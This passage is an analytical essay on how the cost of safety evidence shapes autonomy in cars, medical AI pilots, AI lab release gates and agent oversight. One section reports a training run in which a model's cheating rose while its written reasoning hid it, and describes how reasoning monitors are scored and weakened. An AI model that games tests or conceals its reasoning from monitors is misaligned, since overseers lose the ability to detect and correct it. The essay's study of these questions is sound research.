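Demand and assurance cost are harder to separate than the companies' statements suggest. A carmaker that cannot afford to prove its system safe in rain or at high speed can exclude those conditions, which makes the evidence cheaper but the feature less useful. BMW charged €6,000 for a system that let the driver read a book in a traffic jam on a dry day. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that both German companies consider level 3 expensive and usable in only a few situations.

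Low sales also raise the assurance cost per car, since most of the evidence costs the same however many cars the company sells. If a carmaker spent €20 million on evidence and sold the option to 2,000 buyers, each would have to pay €10,000 to cover it. With 200,000 buyers, each would pay €100. A narrow domain that keeps buyers away can therefore make even a modest safety programme unaffordable.

This account is plausible, but we cannot confirm it from the public record. The limits may have come from the sensors, which often work less well in rain, or from what regulators would approve. To show that the cost of assurance caused the limits, we would need to know that BMW had a system that drove well in rain and declined to pay to prove it.

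The systems that companies sell instead fit the economic model rather well. BMW's level 2 system allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h and lets the driver confirm a lane change with a glance, at a fraction of the cost of the old system, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026). It has less autonomy than the old system but a wider operating domain. A carmaker can offer the wider domain because the driver reviews everything the car does, and the carmaker pays nothing for that review. The driver is also easier to blame for a crash, which probably lowers the carmaker's share of the losses. A company therefore has little reason to pay for the evidence needed for level 3. S&P Global Mobility expects level 2+ to grow much faster than level 3 until 2030.

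The free review may not be any good. A driver whose car has steered perfectly for an hour may stop paying close attention, much like a tester on the fiftieth permission prompt, and the driver has less time to respond.

### Is the middle level the hardest to assure?

At level 3, a carmaker needs evidence about how the car drives unsupervised and how a person who has stopped watching responds when asked to take over. The evidence about the person is slow to collect. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one driver in 1,000 fails to respond in time, the carmaker needs about 3,000 takeover requests without a failure. If drivers spend half an hour absorbed in a film before each request, the trials take 1,500 hours, and they must include a wide range of drivers. People who know they are in a trial may also be more alert than customers. Simulation cannot replace human drivers in these trials,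 but engineers can use it to test an automatic stop in thousands of traffic situations.

The carmaker could rely less on the driver's response by designing the car to stop safely if nobody takes over. But a car that can always do this in its domain meets most of the requirements for level 4 there. The carmaker would then have paid for nearly all the evidence that level 4 needs, while the customer would still have to stay awake in the driver's seat.

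TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) says that BMW's explanation for the retreat, weak demand, is incomplete, and that the company had "managed rather than solved" the handover from car to driver. This is the judgement of an analyst outside the company.

A level 3 car can hand a difficult stretch to its driver with ten seconds' notice, but a level 4 car on the same road has to deal with it or stop, and stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. Level 3 is therefore not always the hardest level to assure. It may instead offer the worst return, because the evidence costs almost as much as for level 4 and the customer gains much less. Mercedes' plans suggest that it sees the return as the problem, rather than the level itself. A level 3 system that worked at 81 mph would be useful for a whole motorway journey.

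### Tesla's supervising owners and Waymo's empty driver's seat

Tesla and Waymo have both avoided the middle level of autonomy, Tesla by staying below it and Waymo by going above it. Tesla sells car owners a level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which they can use on most kinds of road as long as they watch it. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat to review the driving, but only in areas that it has mapped.

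Waymo's choice requires far more evidence, and the company has published a good deal of it. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the crashes of its driverless cars over 56.7 million miles, driven by January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death. But a developer would need to drive nearly 300 million miles without a fatal accident, about five times that distance, to show that its cars match the human rate. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. Waymo therefore had good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths when it expanded its service.

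Tesla's customers drive many more miles, but their accident record measures the car and the driver together. If an owner grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the crash that would have happened isn't in the record. To assess the car alone, somebody would also have to count the corrections and judge what would have happened without them. That judgement takes work, even though Tesla pays nothing for the supervision that produces the data.

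The contrast fits the descriptive claim. Waymo has no driver to share the blame, so it bears more of the loss from a crash and has more reason to pay for evidence. But the two businesses would probably differ in this way anyway. A taxi company saves a driver's wages only if the car has no driver, while the owner of a private car is usually in it already. Waymo therefore had more to gain from level 4 from the beginning, whatever the evidence cost.

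### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In one medical case, a regulator wrote down what evidence an AI system would need to gain more autonomy. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI system to diagnose acne and issue first prescriptions. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month and describes the three stages.

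| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

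The system's operating domain is narrow. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules act as a simple runtime monitor, blocking or referring patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

A perfect record in the early stages would still establish little. Nolla could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 3% after 100 prescriptions without an error, and below about 0.6% after 500. Both error rates would be far too high for a drug that could kill.

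Utah also accepts an imperfect record. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time, miss none of the cases that its fixed rules should stop, and cause no serious adverse events. A system that disagrees with physicians in 5 of 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. A system with a true rate of 8% would have an 18% chance of meeting the 95% target over 100 cases.

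The test is reasonable mainly because doctors already knew a lot about acne and the drugs for it. Nolla said it had started with acne because the condition is "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". That evidence covers the drugs, so the pilot has to test only whether the system prescribes them to suitable people. A company that wanted to prescribe a new or dangerous drug this way would have to produce much more of the evidence itself.

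### What counts as agreement

A disagreement between the system and a physician is not necessarily an error, as Utah's earlier pilot shows. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. In its first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two had found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The system would meet a 95% target only by the second measure. The figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review.

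The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish how often physicians disagree with the AI system and how often they disagree with one another. Comparing the two rates is a better test than setting a fixed percentage for agreement with the system. If two doctors agree on only 92% of cases, a system that agrees with each of them 92% of the time may be as good as either.

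Utah has also tightened Doctronic's requirements. The system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, and now needs 250 in each group of medications. If there were ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have required only about 25 cases in each, and a group with no errors in 25 cases could still have an error rate as high as 11%. With 250 clean cases, that upper limit falls to 1.2%, but physicians have to review ten times as many prescriptions. Nolla's first stage requires only 100 cases, although the Utah office says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. Nolla's shorter list of drugs and second reviewer may justify the lower requirement.

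### The price of the evidence

Physicians' time is a small part of the cost of entering the Utah programme, but it would be a large part of the cost of running a service under permanent review. Suppose a physician takes three minutes per case and costs $120 an hour. Two reviews would cost $12, more than twice the monthly fee of $4.99. Reviewing the first 100 patients twice and the next 500 once would cost about $4,200, which is affordable. If Nolla had to have every prescription reviewed twice indefinitely, it would need to charge more. Reviewing only a 10% sample would reduce the average cost to 60 cents per prescription.

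The application probably takes more time and work than those early reviews. A company has to write a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, supply a working version for the state to test, and answer outside reviewers. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks. After launch, the company has to send the state monthly and quarterly reports.

Sampling is cheaper but gives less protection. If a fault makes the system repeat a mistake that physicians recognise half the time, an average of 20 faulty prescriptions go out before a 10% sample reveals the problem. More go out before the monthly review takes place. The consumer group Public Citizen raised a similar objection to Utah's pilots in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The state's medical licensing board, which learned of Doctronic's pilot only once the system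 was live, had already called for it to stop.

Utah has at least kept the company responsible for a large share of any losses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. Companies must also carry insurance or insure themselves. But the programme can cap the penalties for breaking state rules, so a participant may pay less in penalties for a mistake than an ordinary clinic would.

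These pilots are among the clearest cases in which evidence determines autonomy, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives evidence as its reason for granting more. Pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule", and the office requires more evidence when the risk is higher. Here, though, the regulator rather than the company made autonomy depend on evidence. Without an agreement, the law would not have let Nolla's system prescribe at all. Utah also had to waive legal requirements for the earlier pilots, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

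Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety reasons, but hopes to add some once it has shown that the system is safe and effective. For these drugs, at least, the company treats missing evidence as the obstacle. This counts against simple caution as the reason for choosing mild creams, though it remains a possible one, since a regulator might refuse dangerous drugs however little the evidence cost.

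### An eye test that decides alone

Regulators can also grant a diagnostic AI autonomy before it is used on ordinary patients. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and reports a result without a doctor's interpretation. The agency used its "De Novo" route, which is for devices with low to moderate risk and no existing equivalent.

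The developer needed a trial designed for the purpose, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the system's answers with those of a specialist reading centre. The system detected 87.2% of cases of more than mild disease, above the preset target of 85%, and missed about one in eight. It correctly cleared 90.7% of people without more than mild disease. The agency accepted that miss rate for a screening test. Without the test, many patients would have no eye examination.

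IDx-DR's developer paid to gather evidence before deployment, while Nolla gathers most of its evidence from paying patients. The difference partly reflects how easily someone can discover a mistake. An untreated eye disease may show no symptoms until the patient has lost some sight, so a developer who waited for complaints would learn too late. A patient can see within weeks that a cream irritates the skin or isn't working. Nolla's evidence is therefore cheaper to gather after deployment, provided patients report what they see.

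The narrow task also kept the trial manageable. IDx-DR answers one question about one disease, from photographs taken in a standard way, so testing it on 900 people could represent its intended use fairly well. An AI system that gave general medical advice would need a separate argument for every kind of question it might answer.

### Release gates at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have begun to require evidence before widening access to a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety cases for its most advanced models. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI says that these stricter requirements are slowing its releases. That delay is an assurance cost, probably a large one for a company whose rivals release new models every few months.

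Anthropic has gone further on the risk of misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. These filters are meant to stop people from using a model for harm, for example in a cyberattack. As with auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic made wider use depend on a better automatic check. The pause is better evidence that the company takes the missing assurance seriously, because it delays sales, whereas Anthropic had a commercial reason to introduce auto mode.

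Both sets of rules govern the release and internal use of models more than how much autonomy the models have. Anthropic's filters mostly address what users ask for, and would be just as necessary for a chatbot that takes no actions. A laboratory could release a model that needs approval for every step, or let its staff run an unreleased model all night without supervision.

The rules affect autonomy indirectly when a safety case depends on how people will use the model. If OpenAI could show that a model was safe only with human approval, it could release the model with that restriction instead of withholding it. But a laboratory that sells access to a general-purpose model cannot easily enforce such a condition, because its customers build their own agents and choose their own approval settings. This may be why laboratories control release themselves and leave most decisions about autonomy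 to others.

A developer may delay a release because the test results were poor rather than because testing cost too much. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Cheaper tests would have produced the same result sooner, but OpenAI would still have needed a better model to pass them.

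## Proposals to make autonomy carry the cost of its assurance

A laboratory that holds back a model until it has better evidence loses sales while it waits, but a customer who turns off an agent's approval prompts usually pays nothing extra to run it without that check. Several proposals would change what the customer or the agent's designer must spend or give up for more autonomy.

| Proposal | Who pays first | What somebody has to measure |
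|---|---|---|
| Autonomy budget | The organisation that uses the agent | Value of finished work, computing, expected losses, staff time |
| Permission set separately from capability | The team that wants more autonomy, in work it cannot automate | Capability and risk |
| Tiered certification | The developer or deployer | Share of test scenarios passed |
| Autonomy certificate | The developer | The highest level at which the agent operates |
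| Checkable task splitting | Whoever delegates the work | Whether each part passes its own test |
| Readable reasoning | Whoever pays for the computing | How well a monitor can predict what the model does |
| Free automatic checks | The vendor | Nothing new |
| Liability and insurance | The deployer or its insurer | Harm and its cause |
| Regulatory tiers | The developer, then its customers | Compliance with the tier's requirements |

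### A budget for autonomy

*Beyond Code Generation* proposes that an organisation choose among possible plans for a task by calculating

*V* − *λC* − *μL* − *νH*

for each plan and taking the highest result. *V* is the expected value of work that passes every required check, *C* the cost of computing, *L* the expected loss from failure, and *H* the human attention the plan needs. The organisation sets the weights *λ*, *μ* and *ν*. Every plan must also obey fixed rules on security and reliability, however well it scores.

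Suppose the firm wants a coding agent to update its payment software, and a sound update is worth £500. The table sets *λ* and *μ* to 1 and compares two values for an hour of staff time.

| Plan | Computing | Expected loss | Staff time | Score at £40 an hour | Score at £100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone | £10 | £200 | None | £290 | £290 |
| Person reviews the result | £20 | £50 | 2 hours | £350 | £230 |
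| Person approves each step | £5 | £40 | 6 hours | £215 | −£145 |

Under the formula, the firm pays for a review when an hour of staff time is worth £40, but lets the agent work alone when it is worth more than £70. A firm that counts only 30% of the losses would let the agent work alone even at £40, because a small loss share has the same effect here as in the invoice model. A fixed rule that no plan may have an expected loss above £100 would exclude the unreviewed agent in all these cases. The rule would then provide most of the protection, and the firm would use the weights only to choose among the remaining plans.

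The formula's main advantage is that it counts reviewers' time against the benefits. Organisations that leave out reviewers' time may pay for more output than they can use. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which autonomous agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Review and testing probably account for part of the difference.

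The paper also defines a "verification tax", which is the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. If the firm spends £2 on generation and £10 on the other work, the ratio is 5. A model that halves the cost of generation raises the ratio to 10, even though the other costs stay the same. A team can also lower the ratio by skipping tests, so the paper warns against treating a low figure as a goal. It presents both the ratio and the budget as proposals for others to validate, and reports no organisation that has used them.

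### Permission below capability

*Separating Capability from Permission* describes a simpler procedure from ExxonMobil. Reviewers rate what a system can do on a five-point scale, and the rating sets the highest autonomy it may have. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they lower the level by one and ask again. A system that is too risky even at the lowest level goes back for redesign.

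ExxonMobil has applied the scheme to two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run open-ended repairs by itself, but the company has a person supervise it and approve consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision but is only allowed to give advice.

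The reasons ExxonMobil gives for this difference are close to the descriptive claim. It can compare the data system's output with a known correct answer and reverse the system's repairs. The advice to engineers has no such independent check, and nobody can undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. The paper adds that parts of the engineering work may gain autonomy as automatic verification improves. Deployers rarely write down such reasoning about a system in use. But checking is only one of the reasons, and high stakes or irreversible actions could have led to the same decision.

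Under the scheme, a team that wants more autonomy than it is granted loses the labour it could have saved, so it has some reason to build better checks. But the procedure does not include estimating what those checks would cost. Deciding what risk is acceptable also leaves room for judgement, and the paper defers to future work the question of how consistently different reviewers assign levels.

### Certificates that demand more at higher levels

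Certification could base the judgement about risk on a test. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes such a test. It assumes, without showing, that agents with more autonomy should face more scenarios and higher pass marks, and it does not derive how steeply these should rise. In the paper's implementation, an agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios may go into service, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and the system blocks any agent that scores lower. The certificate covers only one version of the agent, so changing the model or the code means paying for the tests again.

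The number of scenarios matters as much as the pass mark. The paper's pilot used sets of 30, where an agent has to pass at least 29 to reach 95%. An agent that would pass only 90% of all possible scenarios has about an 18% chance of doing so. With 300 scenarios, its chance of reaching 95% falls below 1%. A longer test for higher autonomy therefore provides better evidence, as long as the scenarios resemble the agent's work.

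They may also leave out much of that work. The paper requires tests to cover 95% of the regulations that apply, but the best method in its pilot covered 48% of a checklist drawn from the original laws and rules. A gap can be narrow. For example, an agent on trial at a Vietnamese bank missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names removed the accents from Vietnamese ones. The simulation exposed the fault. Vietnamese law would have held the bank, not the vendor, liable for a missed match, so the bank had good reason to pay for the test.

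The usual objection to certification is that developers learn to produce the paperwork instead of the evidence. A certificate based on half the relevant rules, for example, could still look complete to a customer. Secret tests reduce this problem. At Darlington, the developers could not predict which part of the software the regulator would examine. Feng and colleagues similarly propose that a third party run private evaluations before issuing an *autonomy certificate*, which states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment.

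To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, arguing that the agent operates at a particular level and no higher. The issuer could be a government body, a non-profit organisation or a company. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, although approval might be faster for minor changes. Finding the level can be expensive because each round of testing adds more user involvement, and an agent needs five rounds before it qualifies as level 1. Starting from the developer's best guess would save some rounds.

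As it stands, the autonomy case could make low autonomy cost more to assure than high autonomy. A developer who claims level 2 or level 4 has to show that the agent reliably hands over control or stops for approval, but one who claims level 5 has to show nothing, because no agent can exceed the top level. Certificates would make assurance cost more at higher levels only if the issuer also required more evidence of safety at those levels. Feng and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that agents at levels 4 and 5 may face more rigorous evaluation of the parts that plan ahead.

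The issuer's independence is another weak point. If developers choose and pay a commercial certifier, a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. Requiring certifiers to publish how often the agents they certified later failed would give them a reputation to protect, but only if customers read the figures.

### Splitting work into parts that somebody can check

A designer can also reduce the cost of assurance by changing the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a task only when there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating platforms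 for personal service agents, takes this to mean that people should decide in advance how they will show that the work is complete.

The consultant's invoice from earlier sections shows how far this can go. The firm could split the decision to pay into five questions:

1. Is there a signed contract?
2. Does the daily rate match it?
3. Do the days claimed match the calendar?
4. Did the consultant deliver a report?
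5. Was the advice any good?

Ordinary software can answer the first four. The fifth seems impossible to check by machine however finely it is split, so a person still has to read the report. But if the clerk used to spend ten minutes on the whole invoice and now spends four on the report, review time has fallen by more than half. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by letting the delegator assign some parts to people.

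Splitting a task into parts adds costs for whoever delegates it. Tomašev and colleagues call the costs of negotiation, contracts, verification and the delegator's own computing "delegation overhead", and conclude that delegators should skip the procedure for short, routine, low-stakes tasks. If each part of an invoice cost 5p to specify and check, 40 parts would cost £2, twice the price of a £1 review. For critical tasks, they expect that the cost of monitoring and assurance may make a human cheaper than an AI agent, so the choice between them should take that cost into account.

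Splitting a task into parts and checking each one can fail even when every part passes. If five parts are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 95% of the time. A fraudulent invoice may also satisfy each check and look odd only to someone who sees the whole. Managers may also be tempted to check only what is easy to confirm, such as whether a report exists, and stop asking whether it was useful.

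### Paying for readable reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads this text can detect problems that the action alone would not reveal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models of different sizes that reasoned for different lengths of time. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its behaviour is easier to predict from what it writes. A developer can therefore make monitoring easier by choosing the smaller model, but this requires more computing and slightly reduces capability. OpenAI calls this trade-off a "monitorability tax".

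*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, which gives the details behind this result, scores a monitor by multiplying its catch rate by the fraction of harmless cases it leaves alone. Flagging everything scores zero, and deciding by coin toss scores 0.25. This score allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates, but it is a poor guide to a monitor's value in use. The testers in Anthropic's trial caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they wrongly refused 3% of harmless ones, they would score 0.13, which is worse than a coin toss, even though a coin toss would make an agent unusable by blocking half of its work.

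In the invoice model, readable reasoning is worth buying if it prevents more losses than it adds in computing costs. Unreviewed errors cost £20 per invoice on average, so each percentage point added to the catch rate prevents 20p of losses per invoice. If the extra computing cost £1 per invoice, a firm that bears every loss would need an improvement of at least 5 points, and one that bears 30% would need about 17. Many firms would therefore decline to pay for it even if it reduced total losses.

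OpenAI trained each model in its comparison only once, and one model in the series did not fit the trend. It tested capability in mathematics, science and coding, where these models had done much of their training. It also did not account for the extra time that longer reasoning takes, which matters to anyone waiting for an answer. A cheaper option may be to question the model after a suspicious action and read the reasoning behind its reply. Early results suggest that this helps, and the developer needs to do it only when a closer look seems necessary.

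Readable reasoning is useful only as long as it reflects what the model does. Google found evidence that training can weaken this link in a small run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while talk of cheating fell by 61%. The share of cheating that left no trace in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Talk of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that pressure, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

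A monitor that relied on the written reasoning alone could thus have caught at most about 89% of the cheating at the start and 64% at the end. For a target of one harmful action in 10,000, making the reasoning look better would have raised the number of the agent's actions that the developer needed to check from about 3,400 to 10,900.

One small run cannot establish how general the effect is. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that was hard to interpret, monitoring became much less effective, but a narrower version of the same pressure noticeably weakened monitoring in only one of 13 evaluations. They think the narrow version had little effect because the topics it targeted seldom came up in training. Developers cannot be sure in advance which result they will get, so leaving the reasoning alone is a sensible precaution, though it means giving up one way of training the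 model to behave.

### Free checks

In August 2026, Anthropic made assurance cheaper for Claude Code subscribers by no longer charging them for auto mode's classifier, which uses a little extra computing for each action. Until then, a session with the classifier had cost more than one in which the agent ran with no checks at all. Anthropic now either absorbs the cost or spreads it over its customers, including those who never use the classifier.

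Subsidising assurance is the reverse of making autonomy carry its cost, but it can be useful when the customer bears only part of the harm. In the invoice model, a firm that bears 30% of losses saves £1 per invoice by declining a £4 review, so a subsidy of slightly more than £1 would lead it to accept the review. The total cost to everyone, including the subsidy, would fall from £20 to £14. Making the firm bear every loss would do better still, because it would then give the work to a person at £12. The subsidy makes the agent safer but also more attractive to the firm, which then has even less reason to use a person instead.

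The effect of Anthropic's subsidy is hard to isolate. The company called the overhead "a small number of extra tokens" (the units of text in which it measures computing), so the charge cannot have deterred many people. It also made auto mode the default for subscribers within a week, which probably mattered more. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were driving engineers to bypass the checks. For them the main burden of assurance was irritation, which auto mode reduced whether or not the classifier was free.

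A vendor that pays for every check has an incentive to make the check cheaper, which may mean it catches fewer errors. Customers would struggle to notice, since a weaker classifier also interrupts them less. Regular outside tests with planted errors, with results published for each version, would reveal the drop.

### Liability and insurance

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for the rare, severe harms their agents cause, so that careful firms do not lose business to reckless ones. They also expect companies to sell "liability as a service", in which a provider guarantees an agent's results and pays when they are wrong. This would give the provider a strong reason to spend on assurance.

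Liability leaves the choice of assurance to the firm, which usually knows more about its own work than a regulator does. But it works only up to the value of the firm's assets. A company with £1 million in assets that could cause £10 million of harm would pay for at most a tenth of that harm. Liability rules also exclude some kinds of harm. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A supplier left unpaid because of a faulty invoice agent would have to rely on a contract or other law.

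Compulsory insurance could deal with the limit on assets, and premiums could put a price on autonomy. Suppose an insurer expects losses of £20 per invoice from an unreviewed agent and £10 from a reviewed one, and adds a quarter for its own costs. The premium would be £25 without review and £12.50 with it, and the £12.50 saved would more than cover a £4 review. The discount would disappear if the insurer couldn't tell whether the firm reviews its payments. It would be too large if the insurer accepted a clerk's presence as proof of review but the clerk caught only one error in ten.

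Insurers also have few past losses to base premiums on. If 3,000 insured firms made three claims in a year, the true annual average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 claims, so the fair premium could be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to almost three times the estimate. By the time more claims had come in, many firms would be using different models. Claims may also arrive together. Tomašev and colleagues warn that failures become correlated when many people delegate to the same few agents. One faulty update could then affect thousands of policyholders in the same week, and an insurer cannot spread a loss that hits all its customers at once.

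Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the loss with the deployer, who may then be more careful. But it treats a well-tested agent that stops for approval the same as an untested one that does not, so it gives nobody a reason to gather better evidence.

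An insurer can partly make up for missing claims data by testing the agent. In 2025, Armilla, an insurance start-up, began working with insurers at Lloyd's of London to offer cover that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did at its initial assessment. Such a policy can't be sold until there is some evidence of how well the tool performs. An insurer could go further by planting errors and basing the premium on the share that were caught, but it would still have to guess how often the agent's own errors resembled the planted ones.

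### Rules that scale evidence with autonomy

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already grades AI by its role as well as by the consequences of failure, which are the basis of DO-178C's levels. Its three AI levels describe that role. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it works with a person as part of a team, and at level 3 it makes decisions and acts with much less human involvement. The agency's 2024 guidance asks for more evidence as the AI's role and the stakes grow, but it covers only levels 1 and 2. A manufacturer can therefore plan the evidence for a cockpit assistant much more easily than for a system that replaces the pilot. This favours low autonomy, but because methods for assuring level 3 are missing rather than because autonomy carries a price.

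The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their purpose. Its strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, do not cover paying suppliers, so they would not apply to the invoice agent at any level of autonomy. Within the high-risk uses, autonomy can matter. The Act requires human oversight to be proportionate to a system's autonomy as well as its risks. A system that only prepares material for a person's assessment, or performs a narrow procedural task, may be exempt from the high-risk requirements if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. This gives developers who want to avoid the cost of compliance a reason to leave the decision to a person. The exemption protects people only if that person does not simply accept what the system has prepared.

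The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The assessment put the cost of human oversight for users at a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, that pays for 30 to 48 minutes per working day, which is enough to check six to ten invoices at five minutes each but not to have a person approve every action of a busy agent.

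The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Without those standards, developers would have had to produce evidence before knowing what would be enough, which is itself a large assurance cost.

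Fixed costs are a more lasting problem because they favour large firms. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is more than the price of a €170,000 system, so a start-up with one customer could not recover it. A company that sold 100 such systems would need to add only €1,930 to €3,300 to the price of each. The Act lets the smallest firms meet some of these requirements in a simplified way, but this may weaken the evidence. Catalini and colleagues propose that governments treat verification infrastructure as a public good, so that small firms could use it without paying for it alone. A start-up can also reduce the cost by narrowing its agent's operating domain.

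### Users who leave for an unchecked tool

Any charge on autonomy also gives people a reason to avoid the charge. Avionics firms once moved functions into chips to escape certification, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions begin with the checks bypassed. Suppose each firm's agents cause £10,000 of harm a year. A new rule cuts this to £5,000 for firms that comply, but raises it to £20,000 for firms that respond by switching to an unchecked foreign tool. The rule reduces total harm only if fewer than a third of the firms switch.

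A regulator could keep more of them by making the checked option pleasant as well as compulsory, as Gusto did when it adopted auto mode. It could also apply the requirement where the action takes effect instead of where the firm buys its software. Feng and colleagues propose storing each autonomy certificate with the agent's own data, where other agents and developers could read it. A bank could then refuse payment instructions from any agent without a suitable certificate, whichever tool had produced them. The firm could still avoid this check by having a clerk enter the agent's payments on the bank's website, because the bank would see only an approved human user.
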